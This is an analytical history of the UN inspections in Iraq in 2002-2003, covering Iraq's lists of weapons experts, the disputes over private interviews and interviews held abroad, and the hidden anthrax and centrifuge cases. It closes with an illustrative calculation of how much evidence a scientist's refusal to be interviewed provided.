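Iraq needed only eight days to produce names that it had left out in December, so it probably had not omitted them for lack of records. The reason may have been carelessness, a narrow reading of the request or concealment. Iraq also supplied the names only after UNMOVIC had revealed how many people it knew about, a pattern familiar from the 1990s. The 183 names therefore showed that Iraq could fill a gap that inspectors had pointed out, but they were little evidence of whether it would volunteer a chemist whom UNMOVIC had never heard of.

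### Lists that stopped in 1991

By 6 March Iraq had submitted names four times. Most of these lists explicitly ended in 1991, consistent with Iraq's position that it had done no banned work since then. The exception was a list of 685 people in its current missile programs. Iraq could provide this without admitting to anything, since short-range missiles were legal.

A list that ends in 1991 can help inspectors find witnesses, but it cannot show whether a former weapons chemist now works at a pesticide plant or in a hidden laboratory. Less than two weeks before the inspectors left, UNMOVIC therefore asked Iraq for the employment records, from 1998 onwards, of everyone who had been associated with the banned programs. Inspectors could have searched the records for suspicious patterns, such as several former colleagues from Muthanna moving to the same small company.

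In February Iraq also began to name the people who had taken part in the unilateral destruction of 1991. These lists were potentially the most valuable, because so few other sources on the destruction remained. Blix (2003), in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, argued that if Iraq had such detailed information about who took part, it must surely also have records of the quantities destroyed.

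The suspicion was reasonable, though the names did not prove it. Officials could have compiled a list of participants by starting with the people they remembered and asking them who else had been there, but they could not have worked out the volume of anthrax poured into a pit that way. Interviews might have shown whether the participants had been named from a document or from memory.

Iraq eventually supplied 31 lists, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*, which draws on UNMOVIC's final report before the summer of 2003. Five named experts who had handled or destroyed banned material, including some who had helped destroy the anthrax, but the inspectors left before they could interview that group. Blix told the UN Security Council in June that UNMOVIC had had time to interview no more than a handful of the many people said to have taken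 part in destroying chemical and biological weapons.

### Why the nuclear list worked better

The IAEA was much happier with what it received. Its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) described an updated list of 430 key technical staff from the old nuclear program, with their current places of work. The agency judged that the list covered "the great majority of essential staff".

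Part of the reason is that the IAEA was assessing a narrower list, one of key people, which can be nearly complete even if it leaves out thousands of others. By 1998 the agency also had a coherent picture of the nuclear program and no unresolved disarmament issues, so it knew which jobs had existed and could look for the people who had filled them. UNMOVIC still had large gaps in its understanding, particularly of the biological program, which made it harder to tell whether names were missing.

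The IAEA also used its list of names and workplaces, along with interviews of centrifuge experts, to find out what had become of the group that had done all of Iraq's centrifuge research from 1987 to 1991. Less than a third of the staff remained at the company that had succeeded the group, and the IAEA concluded that the core of expertise had largely broken up.

This was useful evidence while governments were arguing over whether Iraq had restarted its centrifuge program. It was not conclusive, because a small secret project might need only a few of the original experts, and the Iraqi government had supplied the information about where they worked. But inspectors could visit a factory and check whether an engineer really worked there, so a list with addresses was much easier to test than a list of names.

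### How many experts were there?

The available counts range from a few hundred to 6,000. The Iraq Survey Group's *Addendums to the Comprehensive Report* (2005) gives an estimate by a senior Iraqi official who had been associated with the pre-1991 program. He thought probably no more than about 1,100 scientists, and possibly as few as 600, had core expertise in researching, developing and producing these weapons.

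| Number | Who was counted | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| About 6,000 | People in a database given to inspectors, with limited information on work after 1991 | British government, according to the Iraq Inquiry |
| About 3,500 | People associated with past weapons programs | UNSCOM's interviews, documents and other sources, according to Blix; Iraqi declarations, according to the Iraq Survey Group |
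| About 1,000 | People believed in 2002 to be associated with the regime's weapons work | US intelligence, according to the Iraq Survey Group |
| 600 to 1,100 | Scientists with core weapons expertise | A senior Iraqi official, according to the Iraq Survey Group |
| About 400, then 480 | People in the past biological, chemical and missile programs | Iraq's list of December 2002 and its January additions, according to Blix |
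| 430 | Key technical staff of the past nuclear program | Iraq's updated nuclear list, according to the IAEA |

The estimates differ mostly because they define a weapons expert differently. A technician who maintained pumps at Muthanna would count as associated with the chemical program, but probably not as having core expertise. Only some estimates include the nuclear program. The American figure may also include people for work they were not doing, because US intelligence wrongly believed in 2002 that Iraq had active weapons programs.

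The disagreement over the 3,500 matters more because it concerns where the names came from. Blix described them as people UNSCOM had interviewed or knew about from documents and other sources. The Iraq Survey Group wrote that inspectors had identified them from Iraqi declarations. Both descriptions may be partly right, since Iraq's declarations were among the documents in UNSCOM's files. But Iraq could easily have added names to its own declarations, while it would have had much more trouble adding them to records that inspectors obtained abroad.

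The same senior official told the Iraq Survey Group that the numbers in Iraq's declarations were "grossly inflated to confuse inspectors". The group also cited an official of the National Monitoring Directorate, who said after the war that many people on the list had no connection to the weapons programs and were there to confuse inspectors. The report names neither man, so they may be the same person. The group said it could not verify any of the figures.

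Sabri had also said that the long list was full of irrelevant people, but he blamed UNSCOM for putting them there. He needed to defend a short list, so his claim alone is weak evidence. The postwar statement is more credible because it came from an official admitting to deception by his own side, although he was speaking to the occupying powers and may have wanted to play down the remaining danger. Together, the two statements make it likely that the 3,500 included many people of little interest. But UNMOVIC later counted more than 2,000 people directly involved in the three non-nuclear programs, which suggests that Iraq's figure of 400 was much too low.

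### Omission and padding

A government that supplies a register of its experts can leave out people who belong on it or add people who don't. Iraq left people out in 2002, and if its officials told the truth after the war, it had added people who didn't belong in earlier declarations.

When a government leaves a scientist off its list, inspectors can lose a witness and be unable to follow that person's later career. They will notice the omission only if they have another source for the name, so the omissions they find are less dangerous than the ones they miss. A scientist recruited after 1998 could have been missing from every list if no defector, supplier or document had mentioned them. Inspectors who find an omission also have to guess at the motive, and few will assume that a government with a record like Iraq's left the name out by accident.

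Padding a list mainly wastes inspectors' time. If the 3,500 names and the estimate of 600 to 1,100 core experts covered the same programs, an inspector who picked names at random would reach a core expert less than a third of the time. UNMOVIC had 84 inspectors in Iraq in late February and, by the Arms Control Association's count, requested only 54 private interviews before it left, so it could not waste many of them. Padding is also hard to punish, because the people added may have worked at a weapons site and the government can say it was being thorough.

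Irrelevant or outdated names can also harm the people named. The US arrest list drawn up before the invasion rested on the same faulty assumptions as the intelligence about Iraq's weapons. Duelfer (2021) recalls in *Some long-term effects of UNSCOM* that it was extremely difficult to get people released once they had been captured because of the list.

Comparing totals does not reliably show whether a list was padded or incomplete, because it can be both. UNMOVIC's comparison for Muthanna was more convincing than Blix's comparison of 400 names with 3,500, because it covered people in particular roles at a particular site. If the earlier declarations were padded, some of the people missing from the December 2002 list may never have belonged on a list of weapons experts, but Iraqi officials could not say so without admitting that they had misled the inspectors before.

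## Why were so few private interviews held before the 2003 war?

UNMOVIC asked for 54 private interviews in early 2003 and held 14. The Security Council had given inspectors the right to question any Iraqi in private, but nobody could force a scientist to answer or guarantee the safety of one who did. In January everyone UNMOVIC approached insisted on having an Iraqi official present, and later some insisted on a tape recorder instead. UNMOVIC turned down both demands. The invasion was less than three weeks away by the time most of the people it asked were accepting its terms.

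### What Resolution 1441 allowed

Resolution 1441, which the Security Council adopted on 8 November 2002, required Iraq to give inspectors "immediate, unimpeded, unrestricted, and private access" to anyone they wished to interview. This requirement is in paragraph 5, reproduced in full in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations* (2002). UNMOVIC and the IAEA could choose how and where to hold an interview, inside Iraq or abroad, and could help interviewees leave the country with members of their families. They also had sole authority to exclude Iraqi observers.

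The Council annexed a letter that Blix and ElBaradei had sent to General al-Saadi in October, and made it binding. Under the letter, Iraq had to "facilitate" interviews with anyone in the country who might know something relevant. In paragraph 10, the Council asked all UN members to recommend people to interview and the conditions for the interviews, and told the inspectors to report the results to it. That November, British officials were planning to offer UNMOVIC the names of the ten people they most wanted it to interview, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003*.

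An early American and British draft would have given inspectors less choice about observers. In that version, published by CASI, a Cambridge-based group opposed to the sanctions, interviews "shall occur without the presence of observers from the Iraqi government". Inspectors could not have interviewed a scientist who would talk only with a colleague in the room. The final text let them decide case by case, and UNMOVIC and the IAEA later used that freedom differently.

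All these obligations fell on the Iraqi government, and the scientists had no duty to speak. According to the Iraq Inquiry's summary of his remarks, ElBaradei acknowledged in late January that the IAEA had no authority to force people to give interviews. The resolution also forbade Iraq to threaten or harm UN staff but did not extend that protection to Iraqis who talked to them.

The right to see people was much harder to enforce than the right to enter buildings. If guards kept a gate shut, inspectors could report it the same day, and the government would clearly be responsible. But when a scientist said he would rather have a colleague present, the government could claim it had done everything asked of it, and inspectors could not show who had really wanted the colleague there. On 27 January, Blix told the Council that Iraq had opened every site the inspectors wanted to see, promptly in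 all but one case. UN News' *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'* (2003) reported that no one had yet agreed to talk to UNMOVIC alone.

Blix had expected this difficulty. The Iraq Inquiry quotes him telling a press conference, a week after the Council's vote, that most interviews in the 1990s had gone rather well, but that Iraqi representatives had clearly intimidated quite a number of the people interviewed. He said inspectors should therefore be able to see people in private, but wondered whether Iraqis would be willing to talk alone "in the present atmosphere".

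Even when an interview was held in private, the government generally knew it was taking place, though it might not hear what the scientist said. Under the annexed letter, the National Monitoring Directorate supplied escorts to help inspectors communicate with the people they wanted to interview. On 25 January an IAEA team flew by helicopter to Al Jesira, a former uranium-processing site in the north, to interview a man in private. The IAEA noted that directorate officials were on board. He declined to talk alone, and the team interviewed him with one of the officials present.

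### From no interviews to fourteen

UNMOVIC's requests for private interviews began to fail in January. Inspectors would arrange to meet someone at a Baghdad hotel, but the person would arrive with an Iraqi companion and refuse to be interviewed without him, so the inspectors would cancel the interview. On 20 January, during talks with Blix and ElBaradei in Baghdad, Iraq promised to "encourage" people to accept private interviews. A week later Blix told the Council that "the pattern has not changed".

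The running totals show how late the change came.

| Date in 2003 | People asked | Private interviews | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 11 | None | Blix, according to UN News |
| 28 January | 16 | None | Press statement on the IAEA's site |
| End of February | 28 | 3 people had changed their minds | UNMOVIC |
| 7 March | 38 | 10 | Blix |
| 18 March, when inspectors left | 54 requests | 14 | Arms Control Association |

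UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says* gives the January figure as 13 people and the press statement gives 16, but nobody disputes that no interviews took place.

UNMOVIC held its first private interview, without a minder present, on 6 February, with a biological weapons scientist. General al-Saadi, a presidential adviser, announced it at a press conference while it was still going on. A source at the Iraqi monitoring office then gave reporters the scientist's name, Sinan Abdel Hassan Mohi, and Dawn's *Scientist accepts private interview* (2003) included it the next day.

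The timing also suited Iraq, because Blix and ElBaradei were due back in Baghdad on 8 February. According to UNMOVIC, Iraq told it immediately before those talks that three people who had refused its terms were now willing to accept them. UNMOVIC spent about four hours with one senior scientist and two and a half with a missile expert, according to UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews*.

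Progress then stalled, as coming without a minder was no longer enough to get an interview started. In mid-February, at least two scientists came to their appointments alone but would not accept UNMOVIC's format. One was a biologist, whose case UN News reported in *UN interview of Iraqi scientist falls through when he seeks alternate format*. The other was a senior scientist who, according to the IAEA, arrived on the evening of 13 February.

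From 28 February the interviews became much more frequent. By 12 March UNMOVIC had held ten more, while five had fallen through because the person to be interviewed insisted on a condition, according to the IAEA. The tenth was with the kind of witness UNMOVIC most needed, a man who had helped destroy chemical precursors, the ingredients for chemical agents, at Muthanna in 1991.

The three interviews in February, another ten by 12 March and one more before the inspectors left make fourteen in total. The final ratio of about one interview for every four requests is a poor guide to how people were responding by the end, because two out of three attempts in the first half of March succeeded. UNMOVIC also made 16 of its 54 requests after 7 March, so for some of the 40 interviews that never happened, the most likely reason is that the inspectors had to leave first.

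UNMOVIC also talked to Iraqis other than these fourteen. Its inspectors carried out 731 inspections and questioned managers and staff at the sites about past and present work. But they rarely got an hour or two, with no colleague listening, with someone who knew about the old programs.

### Witnesses and tape recorders

Iraqi scientists had good reason to want a witness at interviews. If the government later learned that inspectors had found something, it would ask who had told them. A colleague or official who had sat through the interview could confirm that the scientist had revealed nothing improper.

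The presence of Iraqi officials at interviews troubled the inspectors because a witness who had memorized a cover story could not depart from it while an official was listening. Blix told the Council that he needed interviews in conditions that would make him "confident that the testimony is given without outside influence". According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Iraq had earlier coached the people UNSCOM interviewed about the destruction of some missile launchers so that they would support a false declaration, and it continued to do so until August 1997, six years after the event.

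Private interviews gave scientists who wanted to depart from a coached story a chance to do so, but a well-drilled scientist could still recite the story in private.

UNMOVIC treated a tape recorder as equivalent to a minder. A scientist who left an interview with a tape could hardly refuse to give it to a security officer who asked for it. The officer would then have a complete record, whereas a minder might forget parts of the conversation. He could also learn from the inspectors' questions what they already knew and whom they might interview next. A set of tapes would also have helped Iraqi experts keep their stories consistent, as joint talks had in the 1990s.

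Under UNMOVIC's terms, a scientist went into a hotel room with the government's knowledge, stayed for up to four hours and came out with no proof of what he had or had not said. The added privacy made it harder for the government to punish him for what he actually said, but it also made the government more likely to suspect him of having told the inspectors something.

The first few scientists to accept a private interview would have had the most to fear, because they would have stood out and the government could have traced any leak to them. If dozens accepted, suspicion would have fallen on all of them and each would have had less to fear. That may be one reason acceptances clustered in early March, although a change of policy in Baghdad could have produced the same pattern.

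UNMOVIC kept to its terms for private interviews until the end. On 11 March a researcher in the chemical field insisted on taping his interview, so it did not take place, and the IAEA recorded it as the fifth such failure since 28 February. A week later the inspectors were gone and could no longer question him. In hindsight, a taped interview would have been better than none, but UNMOVIC did not know it had only a week left. Several people had also just agreed to come without a recorder, and if UNMOVIC had let one person tape his interview, the others would have had trouble explaining to their government why they had not taped theirs.

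### The IAEA's looser terms

The IAEA was more willing to accept interviews on whatever terms it could get. Its first interview took place in late December, during an inspection of Baghdad's Technical University. The inspectors asked to speak to a particular scientist and took him to a private office chosen at random, with no cameras or recorders, according to UN News' *UN resumes interviews of scientists on Iraqi arms programme*. Picking the room on the spot made it unlikely that anyone had bugged it. The scientist asked for an Iraqi witness to join him, and the interview went ahead.

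By March the IAEA had interviewed 17 people it had selected, at places it chose. It reported that they at first refused to talk without an Iraqi observer. Later they agreed to come alone but wanted their interviews taped. In the end two people accepted an interview without an observer or a tape.

So the IAEA interviewed more people in this way than UNMOVIC did, although its team was far smaller, with an average of 14 inspectors and other experts in Iraq. But under UNMOVIC's definition of a private interview, UNMOVIC held 14 and the IAEA held two.

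The IAEA judged that most of its 17 interviews were of significant help in understanding Iraq's current nuclear capabilities. It may have been easier to help the IAEA than UNMOVIC. The IAEA mainly wanted to know what engineers and factories had been doing since 1998. It could compare an engineer's account of a batch of aluminum tubes with purchase orders, drawings and the tubes themselves, so it could catch some lies even with a minder in the room. UNMOVIC wanted to know how much anthrax a few people had poured into the ground twelve years earlier. Often it had little evidence except their testimony, which was much less reliable if an official was listening.

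That is a good argument for UNMOVIC's stricter terms where testimony was the main evidence, but a weaker one for missile engineers, whose work inspectors could measure and test. UNMOVIC could have used the discretion in paragraph 5 to hold technical interviews on the IAEA's terms and keep the strict terms for witnesses to the secret destruction. Blix thought most interviews in the 1990s had gone well, many of them with officials present, which suggests that UNMOVIC would have learned something. The drawbacks would have been political as well as practical, because each interview with a minder would have helped Iraq argue that minders were normal while UNMOVIC was trying to establish that they were not.

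### The dispute over interviews abroad

The American government wanted the scientists to be interviewed outside Iraq. It argued that they would never feel safe enough to talk about hidden weapons while Saddam's security services could reach them, and defectors' past usefulness seemed to support this. In December Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, said that inspectors should prioritise interviews outside the country and that Iraq was obliged to make the witnesses available, according to Dawn. ElBaradei was open to the idea. Dawn's *Inspectors may quiz scientists from Iraq* (2002) quotes him telling reporters in Vienna that, if the need arose, "we will not hesitate to use that authority".

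Nadis reports in *Spiriting away scientists* that the US administration asked UNMOVIC to aggressively seek defections, and that some officials favored removing weapons experts by force if they would not leave voluntarily. Blix answered that his inspectors were "not going to abduct anybody" and that UNMOVIC was not a "defection agency". He said he welcomed recommendations from governments, but that UNMOVIC would make the decisions.

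A UN order to leave Iraq for an interview might have protected a scientist better than an invitation, because he could not be accused of volunteering. But this would have worked only if Saddam's government accepted that excuse, the scientist's relatives were out of its reach, and he was willing to talk after being taken abroad against his will. Blix would not compel anyone to leave. In his briefing of 19 December, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Provisional Assessments of Iraq Weapons Declaration, December 19* (2002), he called interviews abroad an option but said that UNMOVIC could take nobody out of Iraq without that person's consent.

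His other objection was practical. He had said in November that he understood the need for interviews abroad, but did not see how to take people out if their government would not let them go. UNMOVIC had its own aircraft flying between Baghdad and Cyprus, but it had no way to get a scientist and his family to the airport if the Iraqi state objected. Iraq was legally bound to cooperate, and Hussam Amin, head of the National Monitoring Directorate, said that the government would not threaten anyone who preferred to be interviewed abroad, according to the American public broadcaster PBS (2002). If that assurance proved false, a scientist who had relied on it would have put his family's lives at risk.

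The hardest problem was what to do about scientists' relatives. Paragraph 5 allowed inspectors to help "family members" leave but did not define the term. A scientist might be able to bring his wife and children, but probably not every parent, sibling and cousin whom the security services could question. Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that an American official told reporters the United States was concerned about relatives who might remain "in a repressive situation inside Iraq". He promised whatever support his country could offer, but it had no way to protect people in Baghdad.

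Even being invited to an interview was risky for a scientist. Accepting would tell his government that he had something to say that he could not say at home, and if he declined, he might still have to explain why the inspectors had wanted to interview him.

Interviewing scientists abroad also required deciding where they would go and what would happen to them afterwards. British sources told the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, that scientists who provided information would almost certainly get asylum in Britain, but suggested that Iraq's neighbors, including Turkey and Jordan, were a problem. In the United States, a Senate bill would have offered residence to up to 500 Iraqi scientists, but it does not appear to have become law. Even if it had, it would have addressed only where scientists could live after leaving Iraq, and the immediate difficulty was getting out. Scientists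 who wanted to go home after the interview had no comparable offer, and they risked being killed, as Hussein Kamel was after he returned in 1996.

Over the winter Blix moved closer to the American position. In December he had wanted to examine the arrangements for interviews abroad carefully, and UNMOVIC was still examining them at the end of February. On 7 March, after ten private interviews in Baghdad, he told the Council that undue influence was difficult to rule out inside Iraq, that interviews abroad might give the assurance he needed, and that he intended to request some shortly.

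Five days later Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, made interviews abroad one of six tests of Iraq's compliance. MEED's *Straw defines six tests for Iraq* (2003) lists the "delivery of at least 30 scientists for interview outside Iraq, with their families". That was twice as many as UNMOVIC had interviewed privately in Baghdad all winter. The test also required Iraq's government to deliver people who were meant to be free of its influence, so Saddam could have tried to pass it by sending thirty well-coached experts. According to the Iraq Inquiry, one American official thought that Iraq could satisfy the six tests fairly easily and that the United States would feel no safer if it did. He had heard nobody in the State Department or on the National Security Council staff speak in favor of them.

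When inspections stopped, the IAEA had settled where the interviews would take place, guarantees of asylum for those who wanted it, and how to identify the people to invite, but it had not yet interviewed any of them. After asking governments for help for some time, it did interview three Iraqis already in exile. UNMOVIC also left without holding any interviews outside Iraq under paragraph 5. So nobody found out whether scientists would have talked more freely in Cyprus than in Baghdad, or whether any would have agreed to go.

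### Why the scientists refused

American and British officials blamed intimidation by the Iraqi state, and they were probably right about most of the refusals. Blix had said publicly that Iraqi representatives intimidated people during interviews in the 1990s. The government had spent years coaching witnesses, and everyone knew how Kamel had died. According to the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003), Blix told the Council after the war that the totalitarian regime had cast a shadow on the credibility of all interviews.

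There is less evidence of specific threats that winter. UNMOVIC's February report and Blix's March briefing describe the refusals but mention no threat to any particular person. The British government published a dossier on Iraqi concealment and intimidation in February 2003, but officials had copied parts of it from published articles, so it should not count as new intelligence about the scientists' treatment. The scientists may have refused without being threatened, because people who had worked for Saddam's government for twenty years could guess what it would think of a colleague who asked to see foreign inspectors alone.

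The best evidence of state control is the timing. If each scientist had decided for himself, some would presumably have accepted in January and some refused in March. Instead, everyone refused at first, three people changed their minds just before Blix arrived for talks, and seven more accepted in the week when Iraq began destroying its Al Samoud-2 missiles. The people approached by the IAEA and UNMOVIC also changed their demands in the same order, from a witness to a tape recorder to neither, though they worked in different fields and dealt with different inspectors. Blix had the impression that Iraqi officials had encouraged people to drop the demands for witnesses and tapes in March, and officials could probably have done the same in January.

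But a scientist could also have had his own reasons to want a record. In late December an IAEA (2002) spokesman said that the agency would not reveal whom it was interviewing. Within days the inspectors' spokesman publicly named a metallurgist, Kathem Mujbel, while correcting the impression left by an earlier statement about him. According to the IAEA, the spokesman said that the agency knew Mujbel had played no part in the old nuclear program, that Mujbel had given it unclassified information, and that the statement had not been meant to suggest that Iraq had a secret nuclear program. The subject was aluminum tubes, which the American government was citing as evidence of such a program. Any engineer following the news could see that a technical conversation might be used in the case for war, with his name attached.

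Interviews could also go wrong for reasons unrelated to politics. In *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a chapter of its history of the inspections, UNMOVIC admitted that inspectors who compared notes afterwards had often understood the same answers very differently. Some audio recordings were unintelligible. Many interpreters came from other Arab countries and could miss Iraqi expressions or technical terms. Even so, some inspectors treated testimony like evidence in court, picking apart loosely worded answers that they might later use against the speaker or a colleague. UNMOVIC recognized that a scientist might put himself at risk just by making a mistake or accidentally embarrassing the regime.

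Keeping his own tape of the interview was an obvious way for a scientist to protect himself against all this, but the security services would also have wanted him to have one. An inspector who heard the request could not tell whether the scientist wanted the tape for himself or for them, and many scientists may have had both reasons. A recording kept by the UN would have helped with the inspectors' mistakes, but the scientist would have had to trust the UN to produce it when he needed it.

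Many scientists had little reason to trust UN inspectors after the United States used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Iraq. UNMOVIC tried to prevent this from happening again by accepting intelligence from governments without giving any in return. Scientists in Baghdad had no way to check that it kept to this policy, and they could read in Resolution 1441 that inspectors would report to the Security Council, whose members included the United States and Britain, the two governments massing troops on Iraq's border.

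The UN also could not offer a scientist refuge in Baghdad. On the morning of 25 January 2003, an Iraqi man stopped a convoy of inspectors near their headquarters and jumped into the driver's seat of a UN car. According to the IAEA, he was removed and handed over to the Iraqi authorities for questioning. Nothing in the IAEA's account indicates that he was a scientist or wanted to tell the inspectors anything, and the guards had reason to be nervous because another man had tried to approach the compound that morning with an iron rod and three knives. But the incident would have given a scientist who heard about it no reason to think the UN would shelter him if an interview went badly.

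Distrust of the UN and fear of being misquoted can explain why a scientist wanted a witness or a tape, but not easily why so many people dropped the demand within a few days, since the UN had done nothing in late February to become more trustworthy. These motives better fit the five people whose interviews failed after 28 February. Each still held out for a condition, although Iraqi officials seem by then to have been encouraging people to accept UNMOVIC's terms. Perhaps the five were following different instructions. They may also have calculated that the government's new attitude might not last beyond the crisis, while refusing an interview carried no penalty.

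## How much did the scientists reveal, and how much could their testimony prove?

Before the war, Iraq's weapons experts told inspectors that Iraq had no chemical or biological weapons left. They were right that it had no significant stocks, although the Iraq Survey Group later found some old nerve agent rounds and mustard shells. But some of the experts had lied for years about how much they had made and where it had gone, and an inspector who caught them in those lies had little reason to believe their other claims.

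### The anthrax near the palace

Rihab Taha's team said it had destroyed all its anthrax at the Al Hakam plant in mid-1991. Inspectors confirmed that anthrax had been dumped there, but also found signs that Iraq had made about 1,800 gallons (6,800 liters) more than it had declared. In early 2003 Blix ranked this discrepancy high among his unresolved issues. Powell dwelled on it when he made the American case to the Security Council that February, saying "This is evidence, not conjecture," according to Fox News (2015).

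The Washington Times (2005) reported that Taha gave American interrogators a different account after the invasion. In April 1991 her staff had moved anthrax from Al Hakam to a bungalow near Saddam's palace at Radwaniyah, 20 miles west of Baghdad. Later that year they had deactivated it with chemicals and dumped it nearby, on land surrounded by Special Republican Guard barracks. Rod Barton, an Australian microbiologist who took part in the postwar questioning, dated the dumping to July, when orders went out to destroy all biological agents immediately.

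The scientists were too frightened to tell the regime what they had poured out within sight of a presidential palace. When Iraq admitted to the biological program in 1995, they decided not to mention the dumping site. Iraqi officials sat in on interviews and handled every declaration, so the scientists could hardly tell the UN without also telling Saddam's government.

The inspectors were therefore right that Taha's team was hiding something about the anthrax. Powell's mistake was to conclude that Iraq still had it.

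Taha's account leaves some questions about quantities open. The Iraq Survey Group's analysts judged in *Bulk BW Agents*, an annex on biological warfare (BW), that Iraq had probably failed to declare thousands of liters of anthrax. They saw only a very small chance that it had kept any until 2003, but could not prove that it had destroyed everything. One scientist told them of three tons destroyed at Al Aziziyah. Another Iraqi said that Taha's assistant had told UN inspectors in 1997 about emptying tanks of anthrax into the desert north of Baghdad. Only the Al Aziziyah account gave a quantity, so nobody can compare the total destroyed with what Iraq made.

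The extra production is easier to believe because several weak pieces of evidence agree. A former member of the program told the ISG that Iraq had used about 550 kg of peptone, a growth medium it had declared lost, to make undeclared anthrax. A manager at a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant remembered smelling peptone two or three times a week while the Military Industrialization Commission occupied part of the building. UNSCOM had found anthrax in equipment from the same plant. The ISG repeatedly questioned the program's leading figures about this and learned nothing more.

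The ISG also could not determine whether General al-Saadi or Hussam Amin, who dealt with the inspectors in 2003, knew about the dumping at Radwaniyah. If they did not know, they could not have corrected the declaration.

### The centrifuge parts in the garden

Mahdi Obeidi, who had led the centrifuge program, said that Hussein Kamel ordered him in 1991 to keep its plans and key equipment, according to the CIA's review of his memoir, *The Bomb in My Garden*. He buried them in a barrel under a rose bush beside his house. IAEA inspectors interviewed him several times, most recently in 2002, and he never mentioned the barrel, according to the CIA (2003).

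Hiding Obeidi's laboratory at Rashdiya took much more work than hiding the barrel. Pauly's *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study of why Iraq resisted disclosure, draws on Obeidi's memoir to describe how his staff stripped the building to its frame, removed the topsoil, and then built an exact replica with no detectable traces of enriched uranium.

When American troops reached Baghdad, Obeidi waited two weeks for them to knock on his door, then telephoned David Albright, a former inspector, and offered his cache in return for safe passage to the United States. Arms Control Wonk's *ISG Bungles Iraqi Scientist Interviews* (2005), which quotes the memoir and press reports, describes what happened next. Albright persuaded a CIA contact to step in, and Obeidi led agents to 200 blueprints, 180 documents and a few critical parts. Other Americans, who did not know he was cooperating, threatened him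 with prison for missing a meeting. Troops raided his house, took him away and questioned him about where Saddam was hiding. He later got an apology, and admitted he had had second thoughts about coming forward.

Obeidi told the CIA that the cache was a complete template for rebuilding a centrifuge program, and that hiding it was part of a secret, high-level plan to restart weapons work once sanctions ended. The White House said the find supported its claim that Saddam had concealed weapons programs, while the IAEA took it as proof that he had never revived the nuclear one, according to Fox News' *White House, U.N. Nuke Agency Differ on Iraq Centrifuge Find*. Both readings had some merit, since Iraq should have handed the parts over in 1991, but a working program would have needed its drawings at hand rather than stored in a barrel. Rediff's *Iraqi scientist gives up old nuclear parts* (2003)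 quotes an American intelligence official who told reporters that the cache was "not a smoking gun".

Kamel's order explains why Obeidi buried the barrel, but it explains his silence in 2002 less well, because Kamel had defected seven years earlier. Obeidi wrote that by 1993 the deceptions seemed to him less a way to preserve the program and "more of a reaction against foreign pressure." He may also have had private motives. In an Oxford lecture based partly on the personal archives of Iraqi scientists and officials, Braut-Hegghammer (2023) said that some people hid centrifuge designs in their gardens for profit and others because they expected the regime to fall. She did not name Obeidi, but he did offer his cache in exchange for a way out of Iraq. His word alone is weak evidence that the plan he described existed, because he was bargaining with officials who had gone to war over that kind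 of plan.

The blog post *The Incredible Story of Mahdi Obeidi, Part Four* (emptywheel, 2006) questions whether the material was authentic, arguing that the pieces Obeidi described do not match the CIA's photographs and that his explanation of how the papers survived is unlikely. But the IAEA, which knew the old program well, treated the find as a genuine relic of it.

The Washington Times (2003) reported that David Kay, a former inspector then advising the CIA, said no normal international inspection would have found the barrel. That is probably true of a search, but Obeidi could have revealed the barrel at any of his interviews if he had thought it safe and worth his while.

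### What a refusal was worth

Taha and Obeidi both kept secrets when Iraq had no stockpile left to hide. Their silence makes it harder to interpret the refusals in January 2003, when nobody would agree to a private interview with UNMOVIC. If both people hiding weapons and frightened people with nothing to hide refuse interviews, a refusal is weak evidence that someone is hiding weapons.

A scientist's refusal to be interviewed privately is weak evidence of hidden weapons if frightened scientists would refuse almost as often when there were none. The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates of how Iraqis behaved. Suppose an inspector starts out thinking it equally likely that Iraq has hidden weapons and that it has none. A scientist refuses a private interview with probability 0.95 if there are hidden weapons, and 0.85 if there are none and the scientist is merely afraid. In 100 cases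 of each kind, the inspector would get 95 refusals where there were weapons and 85 where there were none. Since 95 of the 180 refusals would come from cases with weapons, a refusal would raise the inspector's estimate only from 50 percent to about 53 percent.

How much several refusals prove depends on whether the scientists decided independently. UNMOVIC had approached eleven people by 27 January, and all refused. If each had decided independently, the inspector could multiply the ratio of 95 to 85 by itself eleven times, giving odds of about 3.4 to 1, or a 77 percent chance of hidden weapons. But if all eleven were following the same instruction, the last ten refusals add no evidence and the chance is still 53 percent.

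The timing of the refusals in Iraq suggests that they had a common cause. Obeidi recalled that in February the head of the Military Industrialization Commission told a security meeting that Iraq's enemies wanted to use "our honorable scientists as tools for their hostile intentions." People who heard that did not need individual threats to refuse an interview. For an inspector, the refusals were strong evidence of weapons only if Saddam's government was much more likely to discourage private interviews when it had weapons. It probably was not, because it had coached witnesses until 1997, when it apparently had no significant stocks left.

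Moving the interview somewhere safer lets a frightened person with nothing to hide talk at less risk. The second row of this table, also illustrative, assumes that most such people would agree to an interview, while most of those concealing weapons would still refuse.

| Setting | Refuses if there are hidden weapons | Refuses if there are none | Chance of weapons after a refusal | Chance of weapons after an acceptance |
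|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baghdad | 0.95 | 0.85 | 53% | 25% |
| Somewhere safer | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% | 20% |

A refusal in the safer setting is a real warning sign. An acceptance there is only slightly more reassuring than one in Baghdad, but the inspector would get an acceptance half the time instead of one time in ten.

Scientists' testimony would also be stronger evidence if they were safe. In Baghdad, a scientist would deny that Iraq had weapons whether it had them or not. If half of those who knew of hidden weapons would admit it once safe, a denial from someone in a position to know would lower the chance of weapons from 50 percent to 33 percent. Several denials would lower it further, provided that the witnesses had not agreed on a story.

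The calculation leaves out people like Taha, who was hiding something other than weapons. Before the war, an inspector would have struggled to tell her apart from someone hiding a stockpile. It was Saddam she feared, so she might have talked if he could not reach her or her family.

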